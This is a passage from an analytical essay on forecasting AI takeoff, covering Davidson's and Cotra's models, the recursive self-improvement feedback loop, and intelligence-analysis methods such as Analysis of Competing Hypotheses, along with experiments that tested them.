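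The same loop also changed the forecast date of AGI. Davidson compared the results with those of Bio Anchors, an earlier forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. With the same assumptions about how much computing power AGI would require, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. Help from AI systems weaker than AGI accounted for about six years of the shift, more than any other factor.

Timing and takeoff speed also share causes, above all the difficulty of building AGI. If AGI is easier to build, it arrives sooner and the gap between useful AI and AGI is smaller. When Davidson lowered the median estimate of the training required for AGI by a factor of 100,000, the median arrival date moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. This input affected takeoff speed more than any other, even though it seems to be about dates. The pace of software progress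 is another shared cause. Davidson made the deliberately cautious assumption that the relevant algorithms doubled in quality every 2.5 years, and expected that a faster pace would bring AGI two to five years closer and shorten takeoff too. Chan and colleagues (2026) use a figure of 4.5 months, which is far faster, although the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing.

If the difficulty of AGI stays the same, however, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because useful AI comes earlier and has longer to help develop it. In Davidson's companion essay, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, making takeoff two years shorter delays its end by three years. A forecaster who switches from a slow takeoff to a fast one might therefore move the date of AGI earlier or later, depending on the reason for the switch.

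The exact numbers deserve little trust because Davidson had to guess how quickly investment would rise once the world noticed AI's value, assumed that abilities grow smoothly with effective compute, and left out delays in putting AI to use. Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, and both models use the same kind of growth equation, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the loop will be strong. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because it depends only on AI systems doing some useful research before they can do all of it.

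### Is the dispute really about dates?

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra argues that the dispute between people who worry about AI catastrophe and people who don't is "secretly still mostly about timelines". Even people who worry little now often expect AGI within five or ten years, but many of them expect AI to take a very long time to transform the real world. If Cotra is right, what looks like a disagreement about the kind of change is a disagreement about when that transformation will happen.

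A good test from the essay is to suppose that by mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and then ask how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields will make in each calendar year. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will first improve itself for some months and then produce centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or even days. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI can't speed up its own progress that much until machines also do the physical work of making chips and the equipment used to make them, so the change takes years. Many skeptics think research will go only a little faster, or that AI will merely keep it from slowing down. All of them are given the same date for AGI, but they still disagree about nearly everything that follows.

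Cotra could answer that the parties still disagree about when the world will be transformed. That is true, but almost any disagreement about a process becomes a disagreement about some later date, as the table of doublings shows. Calling it a dispute about timelines doesn't identify what evidence would help settle it. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive wouldn't help, since the parties already agree on that.

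Two people can agree on when AI will transform the economy and still disagree about what kind of event it will be. Suppose both expect the transformation to be complete by 2060. One expects human-level AI in 2030, followed by thirty years in which companies slowly learn to use it. The other expects human-level AI in 2058 and a transformation within two years. After human-level AI arrived, a government would have decades to adjust in the first case and at most two years in the second.

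Takeoff can come late and still be short. A commenter on *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* imagines that superintelligence takes 10^34 calculations to train and that the first transformative AI takes about a third as many. Both could be a long way off, but developers would be able to afford to train superintelligence about a year after they could afford to train the first transformative AI. The commenter gives the example of someone predicting in 2000 that superintelligence would arrive shortly before 2029, after a short and smooth takeoff.

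Cotra's description does fit some people. Davidson expected the takeoff in AI's abilities to last about three years, but thought companies would need about ten years to put AI to work on nearly all economic tasks, if it did what people intended. Someone who accepts Davidson's account of AI research but thinks adoption will take forty years disagrees only about how long adoption takes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe one way AI research could speed up by itself while the economy grew much as before. AI might get better very quickly at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but more slowly at the work that most of the economy needs.

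### Sorting a disagreement

In Cotra's exercise, people assume a date and then identify what they still disagree about. They can also assume a process and then estimate the date. Doing both shows whether they disagree about when takeoff comes, what kind of change it is, or both. For example, two forecasters could first assume that human-level AI arrives at the start of 2032 and say what they expect to happen afterward. They would then drop that date, assume that AI systems take over AI research before human-level AI arrives and that each doubling of software takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and say when they expect human-level AI.

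| With the date fixed | With the process fixed | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | They disagree | Timing |
| They disagree | They agree | Kind |
| They disagree | They disagree | Both |
| They agree | They agree | A single question that determines both |

For the last row, suppose that one forecaster expects AI systems to take over AI research and bring human-level AI by 2032, while the other expects people to do the research and get there in 2055. Both are convinced that only AI-driven research could produce human-level AI by 2032. If the second forecaster imagines human-level AI in 2032, AI must have taken over the research. If the same forecaster imagines AI taking over the research, human-level AI must come by 2032. The two forecasters therefore have only one disagreement, about whether AI will take over the research, and it can't be divided into separate disagreements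 about timing and kind.

Forecasters who assume the same date can still disagree about things other than kind. They may agree on who does the research but expect different jumps, or different delays before businesses adopt the results. They need to identify the source of the disagreement before they put the case in the second row.

The exercise can also go wrong if the forecasters imagine different reasons for the agreed date. One may suppose that human-level AI came in 2032 because it was easier to build than expected, which in Davidson's model means a short takeoff. The other may suppose that it came in 2032 because useful AI arrived early and helped for many years, which means a longer one. They would then disagree about takeoff even if they held the same beliefs about how AI research works. To avoid this, they should agree on a reason as well as a date, or at least write down and compare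 their reasons.

A fixed date may also seem much less plausible to one side than to the other. Planned Obsolescence notes that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect fully automated science to arrive later than 2028, the date the exercise sets. They may have to guess about a situation they consider very unlikely, which is hard to do well.

### How much of the gap comes from each belief

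Many disagreements will fall in the third row, where the parties disagree about both timing and kind, and it would be useful to know which disagreement matters more. The invented forecasters below each give three probabilities: that a feedback loop will begin before human-level AI, that human-level AI will arrive by 2030 if such a loop begins, and that it will arrive by 2030 if no such loop begins.

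| | Feedback loop | By 2030 with the loop | By 2030 without it | By 2030 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Forecaster B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.085 |

A's overall figure is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, and B's is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.085, a gap of 0.365. We can find out where the gap comes from by starting with B's beliefs and replacing them with A's one at a time.

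If B adopts A's belief about the loop but keeps the same views on dates, the overall probability rises by 0.21 to 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.295. Adopting A's views on dates as well adds the remaining 0.155. If B adopts A's views on dates first, the probability rises by only 0.065, to 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15, and adopting A's belief about the loop then adds 0.30.

The belief about the loop therefore accounts for 0.21 or 0.30 of the gap, depending on the order. The average is 0.255, or about 70 percent of the gap. The views on dates account for the other 0.11. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it.

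The order matters because A and B also disagree about how much difference a loop would make. A thinks a loop would raise the chance of human-level AI by 2030 by 0.5, while B thinks it would raise it by 0.35. Coming to believe in the loop therefore raises B's forecast more if B has already adopted A's views on dates. The extra 0.09 comes from the two beliefs together, and averaging assigns half of it to each. A and B could fairly say that between 58 and 82 percent of their gap comes from the question about the loop. The 70 percent figure is a convention for when they need a single number.

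The shares also depend on the year. Suppose A and B keep their beliefs about the loop but consider 2040 instead. A now gives a probability of 0.95 with a loop and 0.6 without one, and B gives 0.8 and 0.3. Their disagreements about the loop and about the dates then contribute almost equally to the gap. A report that two experts disagree "mostly about kind" should therefore name the year they were asked about.

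### What counts as a loop

The calculation works only if A and B mean the same thing by a feedback loop, and people often don't. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish several ideas that writers run together:

- In the weakest sense, a feedback loop exists whenever a technology helps to improve itself. Better chips have helped engineers design better chips for a long time, and AI has had loops of this kind for years.
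- AI research is automatable when AI systems can make improvements as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might still employ people to do it.
- Progress is self-sustaining when it keeps speeding up without any more people or computing power. By the rough estimate of Cunningham and colleagues, AI had not reached this point by September 2026.
- In an intelligence explosion, ability goes to infinity in a finite time.

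Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion differently, as progress so fast that years of advances take months or less. Someone who accepts Ord's argument could think the infinite kind almost impossible and Chan's kind quite likely. In the 1960s, I. J. Good inferred an explosion directly from a machine's ability to design better machines. That doesn't follow in the model above, because progress slows down if λ is smaller than β.

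AI could also speed up its own progress in more than one way. A company can use the income from its AI products to buy more chips and train better AI, even if people still do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their fuller model. Chan and colleagues mostly consider a loop in software alone, while the slow takeoff in Cotra's exercise depends on a loop that also includes factories. A forecaster who predicts a feedback loop might mean any of these.

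Suppose that by a loop A meant only that AI systems would do most AI research, while B meant progress that speeds up without further help. Using A's meaning, B gives a loop a probability of 0.8, higher than A's 0.7. But B doesn't expect it to help much, and gives human-level AI by 2030 a chance of 0.1 with the loop and 0.025 without it. B's overall probability is still 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.085, so the gap with A is the same as before. Their difference over the loop now slightly narrows that gap, because adopting A's lower probability of a loop would move B's forecast further from A's. The disagreement, which seemed to be 70 percent about kind, is now entirely about timing, even though both forecasts for 2030 are unchanged.

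## How intelligence analysts take a contested judgment apart

Intelligence manuals deal with the wording of a question before the evidence. The Defense Intelligence Agency's companion primer warns analysts not to build part of the answer into a question. Anyone who asks "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" assumes that the weapons exist. Anyone who asks "When will the intelligence explosion begin?" likewise takes the process for granted. It would be better to ask whether AI research will come to drive itself and then, if so, when.

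### Checking the assumptions

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down their current conclusion where everyone can see it and list every premise that must be true for it to hold. They then challenge each premise and keep only the ones the conclusion depends on. *Key Assumptions Check*, an online guide to the technique, defines a key assumption as a hypothesis that analysts have accepted as true and built an assessment on, often without realizing it. The check is most useful at the start of a project, but it can also help a group whose views have become fixed after long work on an issue.

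The CIA's primer uses the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002 as an example. Many people assumed the sniper was a white man acting alone and driving a white van. The snipers were in fact a man and a teenage boy, both Black, in a blue sedan. If investigators had written down and questioned their assumptions, they might not have narrowed the search so early.

Suppose someone forecasts that superintelligence will exist by 2035 because AI systems will take over AI research by 2030. Two of the assumptions behind this forecast are that computing power keeps growing and that AI systems improve at least as fast as new ideas get harder to find. If computing power stops growing, the date slips, but AI systems may still take over the research. If ideas get harder to find too quickly, AI systems may do all the research without speeding it up, and 2035 also becomes hard to defend. The check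 can therefore separate assumptions that support only the date from those that support both the date and the claim about the process, but it can't show which assumptions are true.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Most analysts start with the answer they suspect is right and look for evidence that fits it. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes an eight-step procedure (ACH) that makes them compare all the reasonable answers at once. Suppose an analyst wants to know what is driving progress at an AI company.

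The first step is to list the hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently. The three here are: people are driving progress, AI systems are driving it at an increasing pace, or AI systems are driving it at a steady pace because ideas are becoming harder to find. Heuer advises analysts to keep a hypothesis until there is evidence against it, even if there is none for it yet. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American intelligence agencies had reported no indication of a test in the near term. They should have asked whether they could expect to see any indication if India was hiding its preparations. Outsiders should likewise ask what they could expect to see of progress inside secretive AI companies.

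The second step is to list the evidence, including the analyst's own assumptions and anything that ought to have happened but hasn't. In the third step, the analyst puts everything in a table and works across each row, asking whether that item fits each hypothesis:

| Evidence | People drive progress | AI drives it, speeding up | AI drives it, steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest model beats the last one on most tests | + | + | + |
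| Research slowed by half in a month without AI tools | − | + | + |
| The last three doublings of software took equally long | + | − | + |
| The company is hiring more researchers than ever | + | − | − |

The fourth step is to reconsider the hypotheses and delete evidence that doesn't help to choose between them. The analyst deletes the better test scores, because she would expect them under any of the three hypotheses. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is.

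In the fifth step, the analyst works down the columns and looks mainly at the minuses. The hypothesis with the fewest is probably the most likely. Pluses count for much less, because almost any reasonable hypothesis has a long list of evidence that fits it. Here the speeding-up hypothesis has two minuses and the others have one each, so the others are tied.

The sixth step is to ask how the conclusion would change if an important item of evidence were wrong. If half the staff were on vacation during the month without AI tools, the slowdown might not be evidence about AI, and the hypothesis that people drive progress would have no minuses left. The analyst then reports how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one, and finally names future events that would justify changing the assessment.

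Heuer also recommends using the table to find exactly where people disagree. Two analysts can fill it in separately and compare their answers. One may think the hiring shows that people are still essential, while the other thinks the company needs people to supervise its AI systems. They agree on the facts but disagree about what the hiring means. ACH can separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about what those facts mean, but it takes a lot of work. This small table required 12 judgments, and one with seven hypotheses and 30 items would require 210. Artner and colleagues cite a critique that too many of these judgments depend on unstated assumptions.

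### Likelihood ratios

Analysts can also replace the pluses and minuses with numbers, by asking how probable each item would be if a given hypothesis were true. Dividing the probability under one hypothesis by the probability under another gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

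If the better test scores have a probability of 0.95 under every hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 1, so observing them doesn't change the odds or help decide between the hypotheses.

However, an item that fits every hypothesis can still be useful, so analysts should delete its row only if it is about equally probable under all of them. Suppose AI writes 90 percent of the company's code. This could happen under all three hypotheses, so it gets three pluses. But if its probability is 0.9 when AI drives progress and 0.3 when people do, seeing it triples the odds that AI, rather than people, is driving progress.

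Here is the earlier table with invented probabilities. The last row shows the product of the numbers in each column, scaled so that the three results add up to 100 percent. This assumes the three hypotheses were equally likely to begin with.

| Evidence | People drive progress | AI drives it, speeding up | AI drives it, steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better test scores | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Slowdown without AI tools | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
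| Doublings equally long | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Record hiring | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability afterward | 10% | 13% | 77% |

The steady-pace hypothesis tied with progress driven by people on minuses, but it is now eight times as likely. The speeding-up hypothesis had the most minuses, but it is now slightly more likely than progress driven by people. The count misranked the hypotheses because it gave every minus the same weight. The slowdown is 16 times more probable if AI drives progress than if people do, while the hiring is only twice as probable if people drive progress. Heuer knew that counting gives only a rough ranking and let analysts enter a double minus for very strong evidence, but a double minus still can't express a factor of 16.

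Counting also leaves out how likely each hypothesis was at the start. If the analyst had begun with an 80 percent probability that people drive progress and 10 percent for each of the others, the same evidence would have left the people-driven and steady-pace hypotheses at 46 percent each. Two analysts can therefore agree on every cell of the table and still reach different conclusions.

The sixth step is easier with numbers too. If the analyst starts again from equal probabilities and leaves out the slowdown, the probability that people drive progress rises from 10 to 63 percent. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on a single month at the company, so the analyst should look for more information about that month.

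### Evidence that isn't independent

Multiplying down the columns is correct only if the items are independent given the hypothesis. Otherwise, the analyst has to estimate the probability of the second item given both the hypothesis and the first item.

Suppose several employees also tell a journalist that their work stalled during the month without AI tools. Given that research slowed by half, the employees would probably say this under any hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio for their statements is close to 1. An analyst who treated the statements as separate evidence with another ratio of 16 would multiply 16 by 16 to get 256. If the analyst were comparing only the steady pace and progress driven by people, starting from equal odds, this mistake would raise the probability of the steady pace from 94 percent to 99.6 percent. Somebody counting minuses would make a similar mistake by adding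 another minus against progress driven by people.

Before the Iraq war, about a hundred reports on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story. Analysts should have treated them all as the account of one witness. Similarly, in the takeoff debate, if one better model raises fifty test scores, those scores are much closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

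### Indicators of change

Analysts who use indicators decide in advance which observable events would favor each hypothesis, then check the list regularly. Heuer points out that people who have done this find it harder to explain away an unwelcome event. It helps to write down a threshold and a deadline for each indicator, and its probability under each hypothesis. Otherwise, analysts may collect events they would have seen whichever hypothesis was true.

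Analysts can separate the timing of AI takeoff from the kind of change it is by keeping a list of indicators for each. New chip factories are mainly evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. If a company takes away its AI tools, the amount that research slows is mainly evidence about whether people or AI systems are driving progress. Some events, such as an AI system completing a major research project without help, belong on both lists.

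An analyst who checked the list only once a year could miss a takeoff that lasted only months. But even weekly checks wouldn't reveal the start of a feedback loop if the list covered AI's abilities and not AI research.

### Probability and confidence

In intelligence estimates, confidence means how good the information and reasoning behind a judgment are. In everyday speech, it often means how likely something is, as with the fan in Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* who is "highly confident" that New England will win the Super Bowl. Two forecasters may both give a 50 percent chance that AI systems will do most AI research by 2030, but if one has studied companies' internal records and the other is guessing, the first should have much more confidence in that estimate.

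Analysts have long struggled to express likelihood and confidence clearly. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* reports that in the 1970s the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency asked why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters do. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, has since assigned percentage ranges to words. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent. It also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University reports that senior officials had found such sentences confusing.

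ODNI also asks analysts to make their judgments precise by addressing the "likelihood, timing, and nature" of what they expect to happen. In the takeoff debate, the evidence on timing and the evidence on nature may differ greatly in quality. A forecaster might have moderate confidence in a date, because there are years of data on computing power and on the length of tasks that AI systems can finish, but low confidence in a forecast of the feedback loop. Describing the whole scenario as "confident" hides this difference.

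### When and what in the 2007 estimate on Iran

In 2007, the American agencies drastically changed their view of what Iran was doing while hardly changing their view of when it could have enough material for a nuclear weapon. A declassified summary, ODNI's *Iran* (2007), compares the new judgments with those of 2005:

| | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| What Iran was doing | Determined to develop nuclear weapons (high confidence) | Halted its weapons program in fall 2003 (high confidence); current intentions unknown |
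| When it could succeed | A weapon unlikely before the early to middle part of the next decade (moderate confidence) | Enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon probably between 2010 and 2015 (moderate confidence) |

The two judgments of 2007 are compatible because a footnote defined the "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret work on uranium, and excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian. That enrichment had resumed in January 2006, so Iran could stop designing a weapon and still move toward having the material for one. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council that produced the estimate, called producing enriched uranium the "pacing element" because it would take longer than designing the weapon.

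Separating the judgments also showed what the agencies disagreed about. The State Department's analysts thought Iran was unlikely to have enough enriched uranium before 2013. The Department of Energy and Fingar's council had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted its entire weapons program. The first disagreement was about a date, and the second was about how complete the halt was.

Treverton (2013) recounts in *CIA Support to Policymakers* that the analysts had nearly finished a draft in June 2007 that mostly repeated the conclusions of 2005. New intelligence then made them review everything. They considered whether Iran had planted the information and added an annex on other explanations for it. Senior officials kept repeating the main findings through early 2012.

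Most readers noticed only the first clause, which announced the halt. President George W. Bush called it "eye-popping". Iran's president declared a great victory, and other governments lost interest in new sanctions. Reporters wanted to know why the US government had been wrong for two years. But the sanctions targeted Iran's uranium enrichment, which was continuing, and the estimated date by which Iran could produce enough uranium for a weapon had barely changed.

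The analysts had put the halt first because their rules required them to highlight changed judgments. They had also expected the estimate to stay secret, but Bush released the key judgments within a week of its approval. Treverton thinks the most serious omission was the failure to explain that the supply of enriched uranium would determine how soon Iran could build a weapon. The judgments gave readers separate answers to "what" and "when" without explaining how the two fitted together. A forecaster who announces that AI research is not speeding up could be misread in the same way. Some listeners would conclude that human-level AI is a long way off, even if the forecaster still expects it by 2032.

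Treverton also distinguishes puzzles, which have an answer that better information could reveal, from mysteries, which depend on things that haven't been settled yet. Whether Iran had stopped designing a weapon was a puzzle, but what it would eventually do with its enriched uranium was a mystery that spying could not have resolved. Similarly, how much research AI systems do today is a puzzle, while how far a feedback loop will eventually go is closer to a mystery. Analysts who solve the puzzle may mistakenly think they have solved the mystery too.

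### Team A and Team B

In Team A/Team B analysis, two groups use the same information to make the best case for different views. They state their assumptions, present their evidence and answer each other's objections, often in front of other analysts. This takes more people than devil's advocacy, in which one analyst argues against the prevailing view. *Team A/Team B*, another online guide, says independent teams should be better at resisting the pressure to agree. A good debate can show which facts both sides accept and which conclusions come only from one side's assumptions.

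The name comes from an exercise in 1976. A board of outside advisers to the president thought the agencies were underestimating the Soviet threat. George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let three panels of outsiders study the same secret information as the agencies' analysts. The panels examined missile accuracy, air defense and Soviet strategic objectives. The organizers deliberately filled the panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, with people who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agencies did. That panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It also accused the agencies of counting weapons while assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did.

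The exercise hardened the dispute over Soviet objectives. It reached the newspapers before the end of the year, and several members of Pipes's panel joined a public campaign for higher military spending. In 1978, the Senate Intelligence Committee criticized the panel for representing only one segment of opinion. The other two panels, which had narrower technical questions, caused much less controversy. Pipes's panel had combined what the Soviet Union could do, what it wanted and what it would do next into one position, much of which its members already held publicly before the exercise began. Nobody had to say what evidence would change their mind. Adversarial collaborations try to avoid this problem by having opponents agree on tests before they argue about the results.

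The panel also misinterpreted a lack of evidence. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for finding submarines without listening for them, and suggested that this might mean the Soviets had deployed one undetected. Finding no evidence is practically certain if there is no system, and its probability might be 0.9 if there is a hidden one. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is then 0.9, which makes a hidden system slightly less likely than before. Heuer's advice about India was only to keep the hidden possibility on the list, which is much weaker than treating silence as support for it. Similarly, if an AI company publishes nothing about a feedback loop, that may leave the probability of a loop almost unchanged, but the silence alone is no reason to raise it.

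### Date and process in one table

ACH is hard to apply to takeoff because the hypotheses people propose don't all compete with each other. They include "human-level AI by 2032", "an intelligence explosion" and "AI as a normal technology", and the first can be true together with either of the others. If these were the columns of an ACH table, their probabilities could add up to more than 100 percent, and choosing the one with the fewest minuses would make no sense.

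Analysts can fix this by listing the possible dates and the possible processes in separate columns and scoring each item of evidence against each set. The hypotheses within each set then exclude one another. To see how the sets are connected, the analyst can make a table with dates in rows and processes in columns, so that each cell is a hypothesis about both.

The table below applies this idea to an invented forecaster who assumes that human-level AI will arrive eventually. The columns show what is driving progress in the year before it arrives. Each cell gives the forecaster's probability before and after one new piece of evidence.

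| Human-level AI arrives | People drive progress | AI drives it, steady pace | AI drives it, speeding up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2032 | 10% → 13% | 10% → 13% | 20% → 26% | 40% → 52% |
| After 2032 | 35% → 28% | 15% → 12% | 10% → 8% | 60% → 48% |
| Total | 45% → 41% | 25% → 25% | 30% → 34% | 100% |

The new evidence is that several large chip factories open on schedule. The forecaster gives this a probability of 80 percent if human-level AI arrives by 2032 and 50 percent if it arrives later, whatever is driving progress, so it is direct evidence only about the date. But the probability that AI-driven progress is speeding up also rises, from 30 to 34 percent, because the forecaster thinks an early date and a speeding-up process tend to go together. A two-way table shows how strong this connection is, though putting the two questions in separate columns doesn't remove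 it.

A table like this also helps analysts avoid overlooking unlikely cells. ACH encourages them to look for the most likely hypothesis, but an unlikely one may matter more if its consequences would be enormous. Treverton praises a 1990 estimate on the Soviet Union for setting out, on one page, four scenarios for the coming year, each with a rough probability. A review of 379 declassified estimates found no other example of this approach.

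Suppose a second forecaster also gives a 40 percent probability to human-level AI by 2032 and a 30 percent probability to progress speeding up in the year before human-level AI, but thinks the two are independent. The second forecaster's probability of both is then 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 percent, compared with the first forecaster's 20 percent. If an analyst asked about the date and the process separately, the two forecasters would seem to agree. But if both learned that progress would be speeding up in the year before human-level AI, the first would raise the probability of human-level AI by 2032 to 67 percent, while the second would leave it at 40 percent. An analyst can find this disagreement only by asking about date and process together, as in the exercise of fixing one and asking about the other.

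## Controlled tests of the intelligence techniques

Only one experiment had tested ACH by 2004, according to Cheikes, Brown and colleagues in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, although Heuer called it a "proven" process in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, ran the experiment with analysts at military intelligence centers, and the Joint Military Intelligence College published it in January 2000. According to Artner and colleagues, structured hypothesis testing made the analysts much more accurate in one of two trials and made little difference in the other. *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), a short Federation of American Scientists post about the technique, mentions only a significant advantage and omits the trial that showed little difference.

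### The battleship experiment

Cheikes and colleagues tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. They recruited 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and asked them what caused the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa*. The Navy had considered three causes: a crewman rammed the powder bags too hard, friction produced a spark, or a gun captain planted a device.

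The participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds. After each round, they divided 100 points among the three causes according to how likely they thought each was. The researchers arranged the evidence so that friction looked weak at first and strongest by the end. Twelve participants filled in an ACH table as they read, and the other twelve filled one in only after finishing.

To measure bias, Cheikes and colleagues correlated each person's confidence in a cause with that person's ratings of the next round of evidence for it. A correlation of 0 would mean that earlier beliefs had no influence on how people rated new evidence, and a correlation near 1 would mean a strong influence.

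| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| No experience as an analyst | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Experience as an analyst | 0.30 | 0.18 |

ACH seems to have helped inexperienced people a lot, but the other two differences could easily be due to chance. Each of the smaller groups had only five to seven people, so even the large difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. ACH also didn't clearly make people more willing to change their minds. After all four rounds, both groups still gave the most points on average to the hypothesis that a crewman rammed the bags too hard.

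The bias was subtle. People gave more weight to evidence that supported the cause they already favored, but they rarely mistook evidence against a cause for evidence for it, or the reverse. Those two mistakes made up only 14 of 984 ratings. Paul Lehner and the same colleagues published the study again in a journal in 2008, and later writers usually cite that version.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

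The *Iowa* experiment couldn't show whether ACH makes people more accurate, because nobody knows for certain what caused the explosion. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, used an invented problem with a correct answer. They tested 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organization, with an average of 14 months of experience. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH before the test and had to use the technique. The others took the course afterward.

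The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The researchers told them each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe. For example, 90 percent of the Conda but only 10 percent of the Acanda were under 40. The man had taken a truth serum, so the analysts didn't have to worry about lies. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46 percent chance that he was Conda, 31 percent Dengo, 15 percent Bango and 8 percent Acanda.

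| | ACH group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the items were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on a few assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
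| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Some of the totals are smaller because not every analyst left notes or a conclusion that the researchers could score.

The results for confirmation bias were mixed. The ACH group paid more attention to how diagnostic the evidence was. But when they listed future observations that would bear on their conclusion, about as many could confirm it (22) as disconfirm it (19). The comparison group also showed less bias than advocates of ACH assume. Only 4 of the 20 whose method was clear relied entirely on supporting evidence, and most weighed the evidence on both sides.

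Most of the ACH group did the same. Only 5 of 25 followed their training, which had told them to judge the hypotheses only by the evidence against them. In the comparison group, 16 analysts drew a table without being told to. The experiment therefore compared two groups that worked in fairly similar ways. The researchers had also asked the comparison group to consider every hypothesis, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they rejected the alternatives, which is much of what ACH teaches.

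ACH may have hurt accuracy in this task mainly by leading its users to neglect the population shares. None of its eight steps includes using them. Anyone who combined the 12 traits perfectly but ignored the shares would conclude that the man was most likely an Acanda, with a probability of 36 percent. With the shares included, the Acanda are the least likely tribe, because they make up only 5 percent of the population.

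### Recalibrating and averaging

After the task, the same 50 analysts gave a probability for each tribe. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, compared these probabilities with the correct ones. The ACH group was off by 26 percentage points on average and the comparison group by 21. The 95 percent range for the difference runs from 2 points in favor of ACH to 11 points against it. That makes a large benefit on this task unlikely, but it doesn't establish that ACH made the analysts less accurate.

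The analysts' probabilities also added up to too much. The man could belong to only one of the four tribes, so the four probabilities should have totaled 100 percent. Instead, the totals averaged 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the comparison group. When the researchers asked only whether he came from a hostile or a friendly tribe, the two probabilities added up to nearly 100 percent. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect, in which people give a possibility more total probability when they judge its parts separately.

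Mandel and colleagues afterward adjusted the analysts' answers to add up to 100 percent, changing them as little as possible. If an analyst gave the tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, which makes 120, they subtracted 5 points from each. This recalibration reduced the average error by 35 percent. Averaging the recalibrated answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent, and most of the gain from averaging came with groups of only two or three.

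| Source of the probabilities | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| ACH group | 26 |
| Comparison group | 21 |
| All 50 analysts | 23 |
| All 50 analysts, recalibrated | 15 |
| 25 percent for every tribe | 13 |
| The tribes' population shares | 10 |
| All 50 analysts, recalibrated and averaged | 9 |

Mandel and colleagues don't report the errors for equal probabilities or population shares, but both can be calculated from their data, and they make the gains look less impressive. An analyst who gave every tribe 25 percent would have been more accurate than the average recalibrated analyst, and one who repeated the population shares would have been almost as accurate as all 50 analysts together.

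Averaging moves extreme answers toward the middle, which reduces error when the correct probabilities are moderate. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much as averaging the analysts' estimates. But the analysts' averages did contain some real information. As the groups grew, their averages came closer to ranking the tribes in the right order, unlike the averages of random numbers.

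Recalibration can also correct forecasts that are consistently too cautious or too bold. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier work by Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that intelligence analysts' real strategic forecasts were too cautious and that moving them closer to 0 or 100 percent removed much of the excess caution.

ACH did make analysts in this experiment much better at judging which evidence was useful. They rated how useful each of the 12 traits was for identifying the tribe, and the researchers compared these ratings with a mathematical measure of usefulness. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the comparison group. But analysts who judged the evidence better identified the tribes more accurately only in the comparison group. Mandel and colleagues suggest that going through the evidence item by item helps people see which items matter, but that ACH's crude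 way of adding up the scores then fails to use what they have learned.

### Vague evidence and repeated evidence

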